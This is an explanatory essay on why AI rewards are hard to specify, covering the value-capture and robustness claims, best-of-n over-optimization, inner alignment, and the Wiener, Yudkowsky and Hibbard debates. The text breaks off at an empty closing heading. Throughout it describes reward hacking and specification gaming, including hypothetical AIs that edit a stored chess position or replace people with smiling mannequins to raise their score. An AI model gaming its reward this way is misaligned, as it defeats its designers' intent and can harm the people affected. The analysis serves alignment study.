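# Why rewards for AI are hard to specify: how the problem was framed, from encoding human values to withstanding optimization

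## Two claims about why rewards are hard to specify

Reward specification is the problem of defining what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should aim for, in a form a machine can use. Developers of modern AI systems usually choose a rule that scores behaviour numerically, rather than writing out the behaviour they want step by step. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The result is often close to what the developers had in mind, but sometimes the system gets a high score in a way nobody wanted.

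Writers on the risks of AI have worried since at least 1960 that rewards are hard to specify, and they have given two reasons. One is that human values are too complicated to put into a rule. The other is that any flawed rule will fail once a machine pursues a high score hard enough. Several early texts give both reasons, so it is hard to say whether the field moved from the first to the second or held both all along. But either reason could be true without the other, and they suggest different remedies.

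### Rewards, utilities, proxies and pressure

A *reward function* is a rule that scores what an AI system does, and training pushes the system to raise that score. For a chess program, the rule can be as short as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. For a chatbot, the score often comes from a second neural network, the *reward model*, which learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Training the chatbot to raise this model's score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

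A *utility function*, an older idea from decision theory, ranks complete ways the world could turn out by how good they are. Early writers on AI risk mostly had utility functions in mind, because they pictured a machine that would compare possible futures and act to bring about the one it ranked highest. A reward function is used during training, and nothing guarantees that the finished system will have internalized the same rule. This difference matters little when the question is whether the rule matches what people want.

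The reward that developers use is nearly always a *proxy*, something they can measure that stands in for what they want. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the examples of measuring test scores when we care about education and counting steps when we care about health. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified when it ranks options differently from the true objective. A reward that scores every option ten points too high does no harm, because the best option still ranks first. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses a constant error of this kind to show that a wrong score need not mislead.

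*Optimization pressure* is how hard a system searches for high-scoring outcomes. A simple example is best-of-n sampling, in which a model produces n candidate answers, the reward function scores them, and the user sees the top scorer. A larger n means more pressure. When training changes the model itself, researchers often use the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from that of the original model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning had a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n in their experiments, and a model can move a long way in directions that don't affect the score.

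*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being very useful once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower version of this point about monetary policy in 1975, when he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when the authorities rely on it for control. *Goodhart's Curse*, a reference article on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk took place, gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. Paying this way weakens any link between lines written and useful work. Researchers call it *reward hacking* or specification gaming when an AI system gets a high reward by means its designer did not intend.

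### The two claims

The *value-capture claim* is that rewards are hard to specify because human values are too complex to encode in a rule or to convey to a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated it in full in *Complexity of value*, an article last revised in 2016. He measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that would specify those values, and divides the thesis into three propositions. The first is that human values contain many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The second is that no short principle, such as Bentham's appeal to pleasure, can replace them. The third is that they are fragile. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce 0% of the value instead of 95% if the missing bytes held the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy it.

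This thesis is about goals that are complete when the programmers finish their work, with no further look at human beings. Letting the machine learn from people is therefore a way round it, and Yudkowsky treats it as the necessary one, while doubting that it is easy. A set of labelled examples may never contain the cases that would settle the last 50 bytes. So there are two versions of the claim, one about encoding values by hand and a stronger one about conveying them by any means, and evidence could sink the second while leaving the first afloat. (Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, uses the same phrase for something else, the way a simplified metric can come to dominate a person's or a group's own reasoning about what matters.)

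The *robustness claim* is that rewards are hard to specify because any imperfect reward, even for a narrow task, stops tracking the intention behind it when a system optimizes it hard. The mechanism is selection, which LessWrong's article illustrates with a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them typically err by $2 in either direction. The other five would each lose $20, and their estimates typically err by $100. None of the estimates is too high on average. But if the errors follow a bell curve, an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the losing five about nine times in ten, because those actions have the largest overestimates. Adding more options of the same kind makes the winning overestimate larger.

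*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) sums up the later research similarly: the gap between proxy and intention grows with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. The problem also arises for goals that have nothing to do with ethics. In the discussion beneath Arbital's *Complexity of value*, one participant observes that even if all humans wanted only as much diamond as possible, they still couldn't safely make an irrevocable commitment to one concrete definition of that goal. Another asks how to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without also filling the galaxies with pink cars. If that is hard, then specifying a goal is also a problem for people who aren't trying to encode human values.

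The value-capture claim depends partly on the robustness claim. A weak agent working from 95% of a good definition would presumably do mostly sensible things. Ending up with 0% of the value requires an agent strong enough to rearrange everything around what the definition does mention. In Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), it also takes extreme optimization to turn a missing value into ruin. A mind with nearly every human value except boredom spends eternity replaying one "highly optimized" experience.

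### A thousand plans and a chessboard

The difference between the two claims shows in a hypothetical case where an AI system has 1,000 possible plans. Its reward function scores 999 of them exactly as people would, but gives the highest score to the remaining one, which is a catastrophe. Judged by its content, the reward function is excellent, since it is right about 99.9% of the plans, but how dangerous it is depends on how the system chooses among them.

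A system that picks one plan at random goes wrong one time in a thousand. Suppose instead that it draws n plans at random, with repeats allowed, and carries out the one with the highest score. Because the bad plan scores highest, the system goes wrong whenever that plan is among the draws, and the probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. (This is the top-ranked case of a general formula that Wahi uses. If Fᵢ is the share of draws that score no higher than option i, and no two options tie, best-of-n returns option i with probability Fᵢⁿ − Fᵢ₋₁ⁿ.) To see the effect on quality as well as risk, suppose the 999 sound plans have values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the bad plan has a value of −10.

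| How the system chooses | Chance of the catastrophe | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| One plan at random | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Best of 10 draws | 1.0% | 0.8 |
| Best of 100 draws | 9.5% | −0.1 |
| Best of 1,000 draws | 63% | −6.0 |
| Full maximizer | 100% | −10 |

A little search raises the average true value, which peaks at eight or nine draws and then falls, while the average score keeps rising. Researchers call the stage after the peak *over-optimization*.

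Improving a reward function's content gives limited protection against strong optimization. If its error rate falls a thousandfold, to one misjudged plan in a million, the best of 1,000 draws goes wrong only 0.1% of the time. But the best of a million draws again goes wrong 63% of the time, and a full maximizer still picks the catastrophe every time. Wahi argues that AI judges that score other systems' work can have a similar problem. A judge can agree well with human labels on ordinary examples and still make a small class of mistakes that are too rare to show up in its accuracy figure but come to dominate the results once a system optimizes against it.

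The example was designed to put the single error at the very top of the ranking, where search is bound to find it. If the reward function had instead given a low score to one decent plan, no amount of searching would have done any damage. One could also still call the failure a case of missing content, since correcting one score would fix it. But the arithmetic does show that knowing the share of cases a reward gets right is not enough to tell whether it is safe to maximize.

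Chess is the reverse case. Suppose a program can only make legal moves on a simulated board, and its reward is 1 for checkmate and 0 otherwise. This rule contains almost nothing of human values, yet it is robust, because more search gives better chess and a checkmate remains a checkmate however much the program searches. As Wahi notes, a single number can perfectly represent the ordering that a particular task needs. But the rule's robustness depends on confining the program to the board. If the program could also edit the file that stores the position, the same reward would no longer guarantee a game won by playing chess. Robustness therefore depends on both the reward and the available actions, so a rule that was safe for one system may not be safe for a more capable one.

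### Inner alignment

The value-capture and robustness claims are both about *outer alignment*, the traditional problem of getting the training objective to capture what the programmers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a further problem that arises when a trained system itself searches for ways to reach some objective. Developers set the training objective directly, but they don't directly control the trained system's own objective, because training selects systems by how they perform on the training data. Making the two objectives match is the problem of *inner alignment*.

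A chess program could have a flawless reward and still learn a different aim in training, such as keeping its queen, because that aim coincided with winning in its practice games. Its later blunders would not be evidence for either claim, since the reward was sound. The literature does not always make this distinction. Wang and colleagues, for instance, list goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal from a sound reward, as a synonym or close relative of reward hacking.

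### Three questions for any text

Three details can help show which claim an author is making, namely what has to be specified (all of human values, or one task), what causes the failure (missing content, or strong optimization), and what remedy the author proposes.

People in the field disagree about the first claim, often without noticing. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe the role of the reward function as a source of confusion, since some researchers use it to state a task and others to encode broad human values. When told that human values are complex, the first group may fairly reply that the robot only has to wash the dishes. The second group will answer that a robot washing dishes can still break things people care about. A theorem in the same paper also implies that a narrow reward and a broad one will always rank some pair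 of behaviours in opposite orders. Neth presents the disagreement as a dilemma: broad utility functions are plausible measures of value but nobody can write them down, while narrow ones are easy to write down but lead to bad outcomes when maximized. The two sides of this dilemma resemble the two claims, although the second still relies on broad values, because the harm is to features of the world that the narrow function leaves out.

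Many recent authors accept both explanations of why rewards fail. Wang and colleagues name "objective compression", the loss of detail when rich human aims become a simple score, and "optimization amplification", the search pressure that drives a system into the resulting blind spots. They add a third cause, which is that systems and their evaluators adapt to each other over repeated rounds. Accepting both explanations is reasonable, but it leaves open which cause an engineer should work on first.

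The remedy an author proposes is often the best clue to which claim they believe. Those who think the main difficulty is encoding human values want machines to learn these values from people. Others think the difficulty is making a reward withstand optimization, and they want to limit the optimization by stopping training early, capping the number of candidates, keeping the model close to where it started, or building systems that settle for a good enough result. LessWrong's article calls the last approach mild optimization, and adds that a system could exploit a faulty definition of "mild".

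### What would count as evidence

Yudkowsky said the value-capture claim is true if there is no reliably knowable way to write an AI's goals in a short form such that running the AI achieves enough of the possible value. A short specification that worked would refute it. The stronger version, about conveying values by any means, is easier to test because the test requires hardly any search. Researchers can have a learned reward judge ordinary and unfamiliar cases, then compare its rankings with those of thoughtful people. Persistent disagreement would support the claim, especially if it concerned considerations absent from the training examples, while close agreement would count against it. Close agreement would not count against the version about hand-coding, because a neural network with billions of parameters is not a short specification.

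To test the robustness claim, researchers would instead keep the reward fixed and increase the optimization pressure. The strongest evidence for the claim would be a score that rises while an independent measure of quality falls, especially on a narrow task whose purpose anyone can state in a sentence. A widening gap between the two is weaker evidence, because quality may still be rising. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise, with both following a bell curve. If quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of score brings half a point of real quality on average, so the score overstates the gain but harder selection still improves quality. Evidence against the claim would be quality that keeps rising, or merely levels off, across the whole range of pressure that developers use in practice. With enough results of that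 kind, defenders of the claim would at least have to stop saying that "any" imperfection is dangerous and specify which ones are.

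## 1960 to 2009: values too complex to write down

### Wiener on purposes and speed

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interfere with must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they really want. The article, published in *Science* that May, was a version of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959 on machines that learn.

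Wiener's main example of a learning machine was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He thought that similar machines might one day decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Programmers would have to train them on a war game, because gathering enough experience from real wars would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner could go bankrupt with unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

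These tasks are narrow, and anyone could say in a sentence what the factory owner wanted. Wiener's concern is therefore closer to the robustness claim than to the value-capture claim. But when he worried about a machine's strength, he mostly meant its speed. A machine may finish acting before people have the information they need to stop it, so he proposed that human understanding of the machine keep pace with its performance. He did not discuss what happens when a machine searches a wider range of options.

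Wiener came closer to that in *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated 1963. He retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener wrote that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. A machine playing a war game would pursue victory even if it meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of victory. That failure seems fixable by adding the missing condition, but Wiener also thought failsafe devices were of very little use against dangers that nobody had recognized yet, which is a problem for any list of conditions.

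In the same book, Wiener nearly states the robustness claim. He wrote that an inadequate view of human purpose had been fairly harmless in the past only because technical limits kept people from acting on it very effectively. He concluded that engineers must get used to formulating human purposes, but didn't suggest that those purposes might be too complicated to formulate. In 2013, a LessWrong user remarked in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* that the paper overlapped strongly with the forum's own themes. This was right about the literal-minded machines, but the complexity of human values was a later addition.

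### Friendly AI before the wishes

That addition was largely Yudkowsky's, and his first version was fairly optimistic. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he considered a stock objection in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He replied that the story is persuasive because everyone in the audience can see that this behaviour is unfriendly. He argued that people use a great deal of internal complexity to make such judgements, and that an AI that fully understood this complexity might need no compromises in its design.

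Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. *Content* was getting a particular decision right, *acquisition* was building an AI that could learn what is friendly, and *structure* was building one that wanted to learn it. He considered acquisition probably harder than structure, but thought researchers would have to solve the general problem of learning anyway before they could build an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous. He called mistakes in content "small risks" if the system could learn. In principle, he thought, the programmers might need no theory of ethics and could answer the AI's questions about hypothetical cases instead, although he listed reasons why this could go wrong.

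In the 2001 book, Yudkowsky asked for a very broad specification, covering any moral question a human could answer, but he did not treat that breadth as the main obstacle. He worried most about an AI that did not want to correct its mistakes. He also insisted on a design that would hold up even if the AI became very powerful. He argued that an AI that stays friendly with advanced nanotechnology at its disposal can probably be trusted with a city's traffic, but the reverse may not be true, just as a bridge built for minivans may not support a tank.

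*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) was Yudkowsky's attempt to say what a friendly AI should aim for. He began by saying that choosing something nice for the AI to do was only "midway" in difficulty, and that the hard part was designing any stable target that would not wipe out humanity by default. His examples were an AI trained to make people smile and an AI whose target is a reward button that pleased users press. The second might fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers representing its total reward. This is the robustness claim, that a crude measure fails under a very powerful optimizer, and the paper makes it before discussing how rich human values are.

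The value-capture claim appears in his attack on people who wanted to give AIs a short list of moral principles. Suppose human values are a sum of many components:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

The number 245 is only illustrative, and Yudkowsky noted that human psychology does not really run on utility functions. If ten commandments gave the AI rough copies, V₁ to V₁₀, of the first ten components, each copy would differ slightly from the original. Yudkowsky set that error aside and focused on U₁₁ to U₂₄₅, which the AI would disregard entirely. It might, for example, keep people safe from harm at the cost of their liberty.

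The formula describes a value missing from the objective, but how much harm the omission does again depends on how strong the optimizer is. A strong optimizer would sacrifice any amount of liberty for the slightest gain in safety, because liberty has no weight in the sum it maximizes.

Yudkowsky proposed having the AI work out what people would want, instead of giving it a list of values. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him. *Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this idea to everybody. It is what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, counting only the wishes that agree. The programmers specify a procedure for finding this out, and the AI gets most of the detail about human values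 from studying people.

Some of the proposal's safeguards limited optimization. If people's extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI was to leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky also guessed that people would want the system to settle for a satisfactory result, a kind of emergency first aid for civilization, and leave the rest to them.

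The questions Yudkowsky printed at the end were mostly about politics. Christian Rovner worried that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real possibility and said he saw no way to rule it out without the programmers, in effect, taking over the world. Samantha Atkins asked whether the vision of a few unusually wise people might be a better goal. Others asked how accurate the extrapolation had to be, or whether a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would itself be a person. None of the questioners defended a short list of principles. Yudkowsky also discouraged speculation about what the procedure would produce by asking people on his mailing list to donate $10 for 48 hours of speculating, though they could point out problems for free.

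### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the fullest early argument that a goal cannot be written down safely. It describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no intelligence and takes no instructions in English. A tiny time machine inside it resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so its owner only experiences a future in which that outcome occurs.

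The owner controls the pump with a *future function*, which gives each outcome a probability of triggering a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin comes up tails with odds of 99 to 1. In general, if an outcome would ordinarily have probability p and triggers a reset with probability r, its final probability is proportional to p(1 − r). The owner can also use the function to seek as much of something as possible without knowing the largest amount available. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that spits out money, with a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, which multiplies the odds of $100 against $10 by ten. The pump breaks down if the request is too improbable.

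Now the owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the owner is in a wheelchair and cannot go in. The pump has scanners and can match patterns, so the owner holds up a photograph of her, has the pump pick out her whole body, and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her shattered body high into the air, rapidly increasing her distance from the centre.

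The pump comes with an Emergency Regret Button for such cases. Whatever function the pump is given, any future in which the owner presses the button automatically gets a reset probability of nearly 1, which should rule out outcomes the owner would regret. As the owner reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them. Pressing the button is a proxy for regret, and the pump selects a future in which nobody presses it.

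Suppose the owner patches the function so that any future that scatters the building's materials too widely almost certainly triggers a reset. The mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A longer wish might forbid exploding the building, crumbling its walls, or having a rescue worker carry out her body after the fire. Yudkowsky compares adding such rules to programming arithmetic one sum at a time. People reject a plan to blow up the building because they foresee that their mother would die, not because they already have a rule against it. An owner who writes a separate rule for each bad plan would eventually need a giant table of judgements about every possible future.

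Her survival isn't the only thing missing, either. The owner would rather have her unburnt than burnt, and led out by a firefighter than seized by a purple monster. It would be acceptable for the family dog to die in saving her, but better if it lived. Yudkowsky goes on to convicted murderers, the last copies of a Bach fugue and a mother with eighteen months to live, and concludes: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The only safe genie shares all of its owner's standards of judgement, and with a genie like that there is no need to wish. He says nothing about how to build one. (In May 2024 he added a note disputing one later reading of the essay.)

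### What a weaker pump would do

The story's conclusion is about morality, but much of what happens in it depends on how powerful the search is. Yudkowsky exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent", and he observes that more powerful ones would fling the mother out of the solar system. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the power of the search matters. Suppose that ordinarily a firefighter has a one in a hundred chance of carrying her to a point 30 metres from the centre, and a gas explosion has a one in a million chance of throwing her 300 metres. If 1 − r grows tenfold with every 30 metres, the explosion's odds relative to the firefighter's rise by a factor of a billion, which makes the explosion 100,000 times as likely.

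The owner could instead have the pump treat equally all futures in which the mother is outside the building, and reset the others. The firefighter then remains 10,000 times as likely as the explosion, because the pump favors neither. The wish still leaves out her life, her health and the dog, but most of the danger from exotic outcomes is gone because the pump no longer rewards extremes.

Even with the gentler pump, the wish is not safe. Falling from a window is a fairly ordinary way out of a burning building, and if it had a one in fifty chance, the pump would produce a fall twice as often as a rescue. That failure happens because the wish doesn't mention her survival, and it needs hardly any search. The explosion depends on both the omission and a strong push, since mentioning her survival would have ruled it out and a weaker push would have made it very unlikely. The regret button is the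 story's clearest example of the robustness claim, because the intention behind it was simple and the pump defeated it by acting on the measurement.

Yudkowsky also describes how some biologists once expected natural selection on whole groups to make animals restrain their breeding when populations needed to stay small. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. He used this to show that people overlook solutions they would never choose themselves. It is also evidence that selecting strongly for a simple target can go badly wrong.

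### A long message and a fragile one

When Yudkowsky called human values complex, he was referring to the length of the shortest program that would specify them, which mathematicians call *Kolmogorov complexity*. A million 1s in a row have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it. A brain is finite, so some finite program describes every judgement its owner would make. Yudkowsky argued that even the shortest such program is long, because we value many things that do not reduce to happiness or reproductive fitness.

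The finite brain puts an upper limit on the length of the message, but the essay does not prove a lower one. Its case for a long message is the list of dogs, murderers and fugues, which each seem to need their own judgement. The list is suggestive, but long lists of facts sometimes turn out to follow from a short rule. Yudkowsky later accepted on Arbital that nobody can definitely establish the thesis without first settling what makes a value judgement correct. His intuitive case was that people value more than one thing, and that many of these things do not seem to have simple definitions.

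The claim that human values are fragile is separate from the claim that they are complex. It concerns what happens when part of the description is wrong. A digital photograph takes millions of bits to store but survives a few wrong pixels, while one wrong digit in a short telephone number reaches a stranger. Human values could therefore be complex without being fragile. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that they are both, using the example of a mind with every human value except boredom. He claimed that losing any one of several values would leave the future worth almost nothing, though he did not claim this of every value. He wanted the machine's goals to inherit human values in detail, including the standards by which people revise them.

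Taken together, these two claims make a short specification look hopeless. Complexity implies that it will leave something out, and fragility implies that the omission may well be one of the ruinous ones. It still takes a strong optimizer to turn the omission into ruin. (Researchers later built formal models of when a missing value is fatal.)

In 2011 Yudkowsky summarized this case in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. The abstract of its short conference version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), describes two common reactions to the problem of making a superintelligent AI turn out well. Some people propose a simple design that they think is enough, while others reply that constraining our creations is undesirable or unnecessary. Yudkowsky thought the problem could be solved, but not simply, and recommended "detailed learning of and inheritance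 from human values" as the basis for further reflection.

### What readers objected

In 2007 and later, some readers of the wishes essay looked for a shortcut. One proposed wishing for the genie to interpret wishes as the wisher would. Another replied that large parts of a person's interpretation do not exist until somebody asks, so the genie would need a model of the person good enough to answer questions that person had never considered. A third pointed out that the hard cases are often the ones that matter least. This reader would hardly mind if the genie wrongly chose a 201-year life with a 21% risk of a painful death over a 200-year life with a 20% risk. Turning the wisher into a fungal colony would be a terrible mistake, but an easy one to foresee. This is a good reply to the idea that every error in a value system is dangerous, but it works only for a genie that can learn what people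 think, which the Outcome Pump cannot do.

Another reader would have used the pump anyway, since the mother was going to die without it and ruling out even some of the bad outcomes might help. That seems right for one burning building. Someone replied in the same discussion that with a superhuman AI, the potential harm is almost unlimited. The two sides therefore disagreed more about how powerful the system granting the wish would be than about what the wish leaves out.

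*Value is Fragile* met more basic disagreement. The economist Robin Hanson had read the whole series of posts leading up to it but rejected its conclusion, and asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that we call evolution's path fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. To another critic he described the difficulty as "big space, small target, poor aim". A different reader objected that nobody can say most possible goals lead to a dull future without first specifying how to count possible goals. This is a real gap in the argument, because the chance of missing a target depends on how the designers aim, and a system that learns from people does not get its goals at random.

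One commenter accepted that a machine relentlessly optimizing an imprecise goal would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if a single agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage, because competition would otherwise stop any one goal from taking over. On this view, the value-capture argument assumes that one agent will dominate, and the complexity of human values doesn't support that assumption.

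In a LessWrong thread on the 2011 paper, a critic also disputed the point about boredom, arguing that any capable agent will avoid useless repetition because exploring new options helps it reach almost any goal. Yudkowsky worried that such an agent would explore for a while and then repeat the best thing it had found. The critic replied that an agent expanding through a galaxy would have so much to learn that exploring would take a very long time. This would postpone the dull future without making the agent value novelty for its own sake, but the critic did not think the difference mattered.

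The thread also quotes a complaint from another blog that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, since nobody seriously believed any longer that a simple goal system would be enough. The commenter added that even Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist behind the smiling-face proposal, had complex goals in mind when he wrote of keeping humans happy, but "did not communicate this well".

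## 2001 to 2008: the dispute over learning a reward from smiling faces

### A machine that recognizes happiness

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin, was as sceptical as Yudkowsky about short lists of moral rules. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. He objected that laws are ambiguous and take judgement to apply, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He thought engineers should instead control what reinforces a machine's learning.

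Under his plan, fairly simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the recognizer into a more intelligent machine, so that human happiness reinforced its behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machine could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values.

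This resembles RLHF, with the recognizer in the place of the reward model.

| | Hibbard's design | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who teaches the recognizer or reward model | Experts in human behaviour (in his 2003 version) | People who compare a system's answers |
| What it scores | People's expressions | The answers themselves |
| What its score trains | A more intelligent machine acting in the world | Usually a chatbot |
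| Whether it changes later | Fixed in 2001, continually relearned in 2004 | Developers can leave it fixed or retrain it on new comparisons |

In both designs, people teach a network to make a judgement, and the network then makes it in their place while another system learns. But a reward model scores the chatbot's answer directly, so the chatbot can exploit the model just by writing something the model overrates. Hibbard's recognizer observes people, so his machine could also raise its score by altering them or making things that resemble them.

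Hibbard did foresee one problem with such a reward, and warned against maximizing average happiness because that could reinforce behaviour that kills unhappy people. If nine people have a happiness of 8 and a tenth has −2, the average is 7, and it rises to 8 if the tenth person dies. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard suggested that the machine keep counting people after they die, at the unhappiest possible value. If that value is −10, the same death lowers the average to 6.2, so the fix works in this case, but only because Hibbard had foreseen the problem.

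### Mannequins and mothers

Yudkowsky's early objections were about what the reward left out. In December 2002, in the mailing-list thread *FAI and SSSM*, he asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted, and how the design would recover from its programmers' philosophical mistakes. He also argued that human altruism came from very specific evolutionary pressures that no AI would share. Reinforcement alone would not give a machine the same moral complexity, he said, so designers would have to transfer it.

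The argument resumed in May 2003, after Hibbard criticized the Singularity Institute's guidelines for leaving key terms undefined. He thought this would let wealthy organizations interpret the terms to suit themselves. Yudkowsky was more worried about people getting the definitions wrong by accident. He thought anyone who built an AI without a deep understanding of the problem would effectively be committing suicide, because "the AI would not hear what they thought they had said".

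Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help. On 29 May, Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, which he guessed might be 10¹⁵ operations per second, must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. A recognizer trained by experts in human behaviour would define happiness. Yudkowsky replied the same day that a pleasure drug would satisfy this definition, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He said the machine would appear to work until it could physically replace people with mannequins, or until it calculated that it could win the resulting fight.

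Hibbard answered that a loop for satisfying immediate values has nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent machine would model the world to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour, and that this model would equate happiness with things like family life, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation. Babies first love their mothers for simple things like milk and warmth, he wrote, but learning connects these to a much richer set of values. He himself loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. Earlier that month, he had written that starting from simple measures of happiness would let a machine's values evolve along with human ones.

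A very intelligent machine would probably learn what makes people happy, but it wouldn't necessarily act on this knowledge, because the recognizer still determines its reward. If mannequins score higher than contented families, the machine loses nothing by its own standard when it chooses mannequins, however well it understands families. Long-term planning doesn't help either, since a mannequin can smile for longer than a person can. The comparison with babies assumes that reinforcement will enrich a machine's values as growing up enriches a child's, which Yudkowsky had already disputed.

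Hibbard also complained that the mannequin objection would count against any definition of values based on what a machine can observe. He meant this as a reason to reject the objection, but his point is close to the robustness claim.

### Tanks, smiles and many possible concepts

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI risk, in which he quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether the result would be a galaxy tiled with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". The chapter also included a story about tanks, which he retold at greater length in *Magical Categories* (2008). He admitted that the story might not be true and that he had never found an original source.

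In the story, US Army researchers have 200 photographs, half showing camouflaged tanks among trees and half showing only trees. They train a neural network on 100 of them, and it classifies the other 100 perfectly. But when the Pentagon runs its own tests, the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Testing it on the other 100 photographs could not reveal this, because the tanks in those had also been photographed on cloudy days.

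Yudkowsky argued that, in general, labelled examples never determine which concept they are examples of. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into positive and negative cases. With only three pixels, there are 8 possible images and 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them. Labelling five of the images leaves 8 possible divisions, and each of the other three images is positive in four of these and negative in four. How a learner classifies an unlabelled image therefore depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others.

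He applied this to smiles with two small datasets. The AI trains on the first while young, with three smiles as positive examples and various frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. The second, which it encounters as a superintelligence, contains a new smile, two molecular smiley faces, and some frowns, cats, galaxies and nanofactories. One rule that fits the training data accepts only the new smile from the second set, while another also accepts the molecular faces, and nothing in the training examples favours the rule people would prefer.

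On 5 June 2006, in a thread called *Two draft papers*, Hibbard wrote that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He argued that a recognizer built when superintelligence was feasible would be more accurate than people and would not be fooled by smiley faces. His *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called it contradictory to imagine an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human one.

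Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was confusing discrimination with classification. Any program can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels, but whether a photograph counts as a positive example depends on what somebody wants to detect. If the army had wanted a weather detector, a network that learned to detect tanks would have been wrong. Even a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if trained on the same photographs.

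Hibbard gave a better answer on 15 June. He pointed out that people agree about most classifications, and almost unanimously about what counts as a human being. If a machine's classifications are reinforced when they match people's, a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do. That deals with the smiley faces, provided that people get the chance to reject them. The two men also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard had not produced any algorithm without the problem, and Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had not shown that every algorithm has it.

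The argument from many possible concepts falls under the stronger version of the value-capture claim, which is about conveying values by any means. The network in the tank story fails on ordinary photographs, even though nothing is searching for images that fool it. But a tank is not a moral concept, so the story alone doesn't show anything specific to human values. Yudkowsky connected the argument to values by claiming that "smile" is an unnatural category, whose boundary depends on our purposes. Someone sorting artworks may well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but Hibbard would not want his AI to produce more painted smiles.

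Counting concepts does show that examples alone cannot guarantee success. It doesn't show that failure is likely, since a learner with a suitable inductive bias might usually choose the rule people had in mind. (Critics later argued that language models do exactly this.)

### Cases that nobody has labelled

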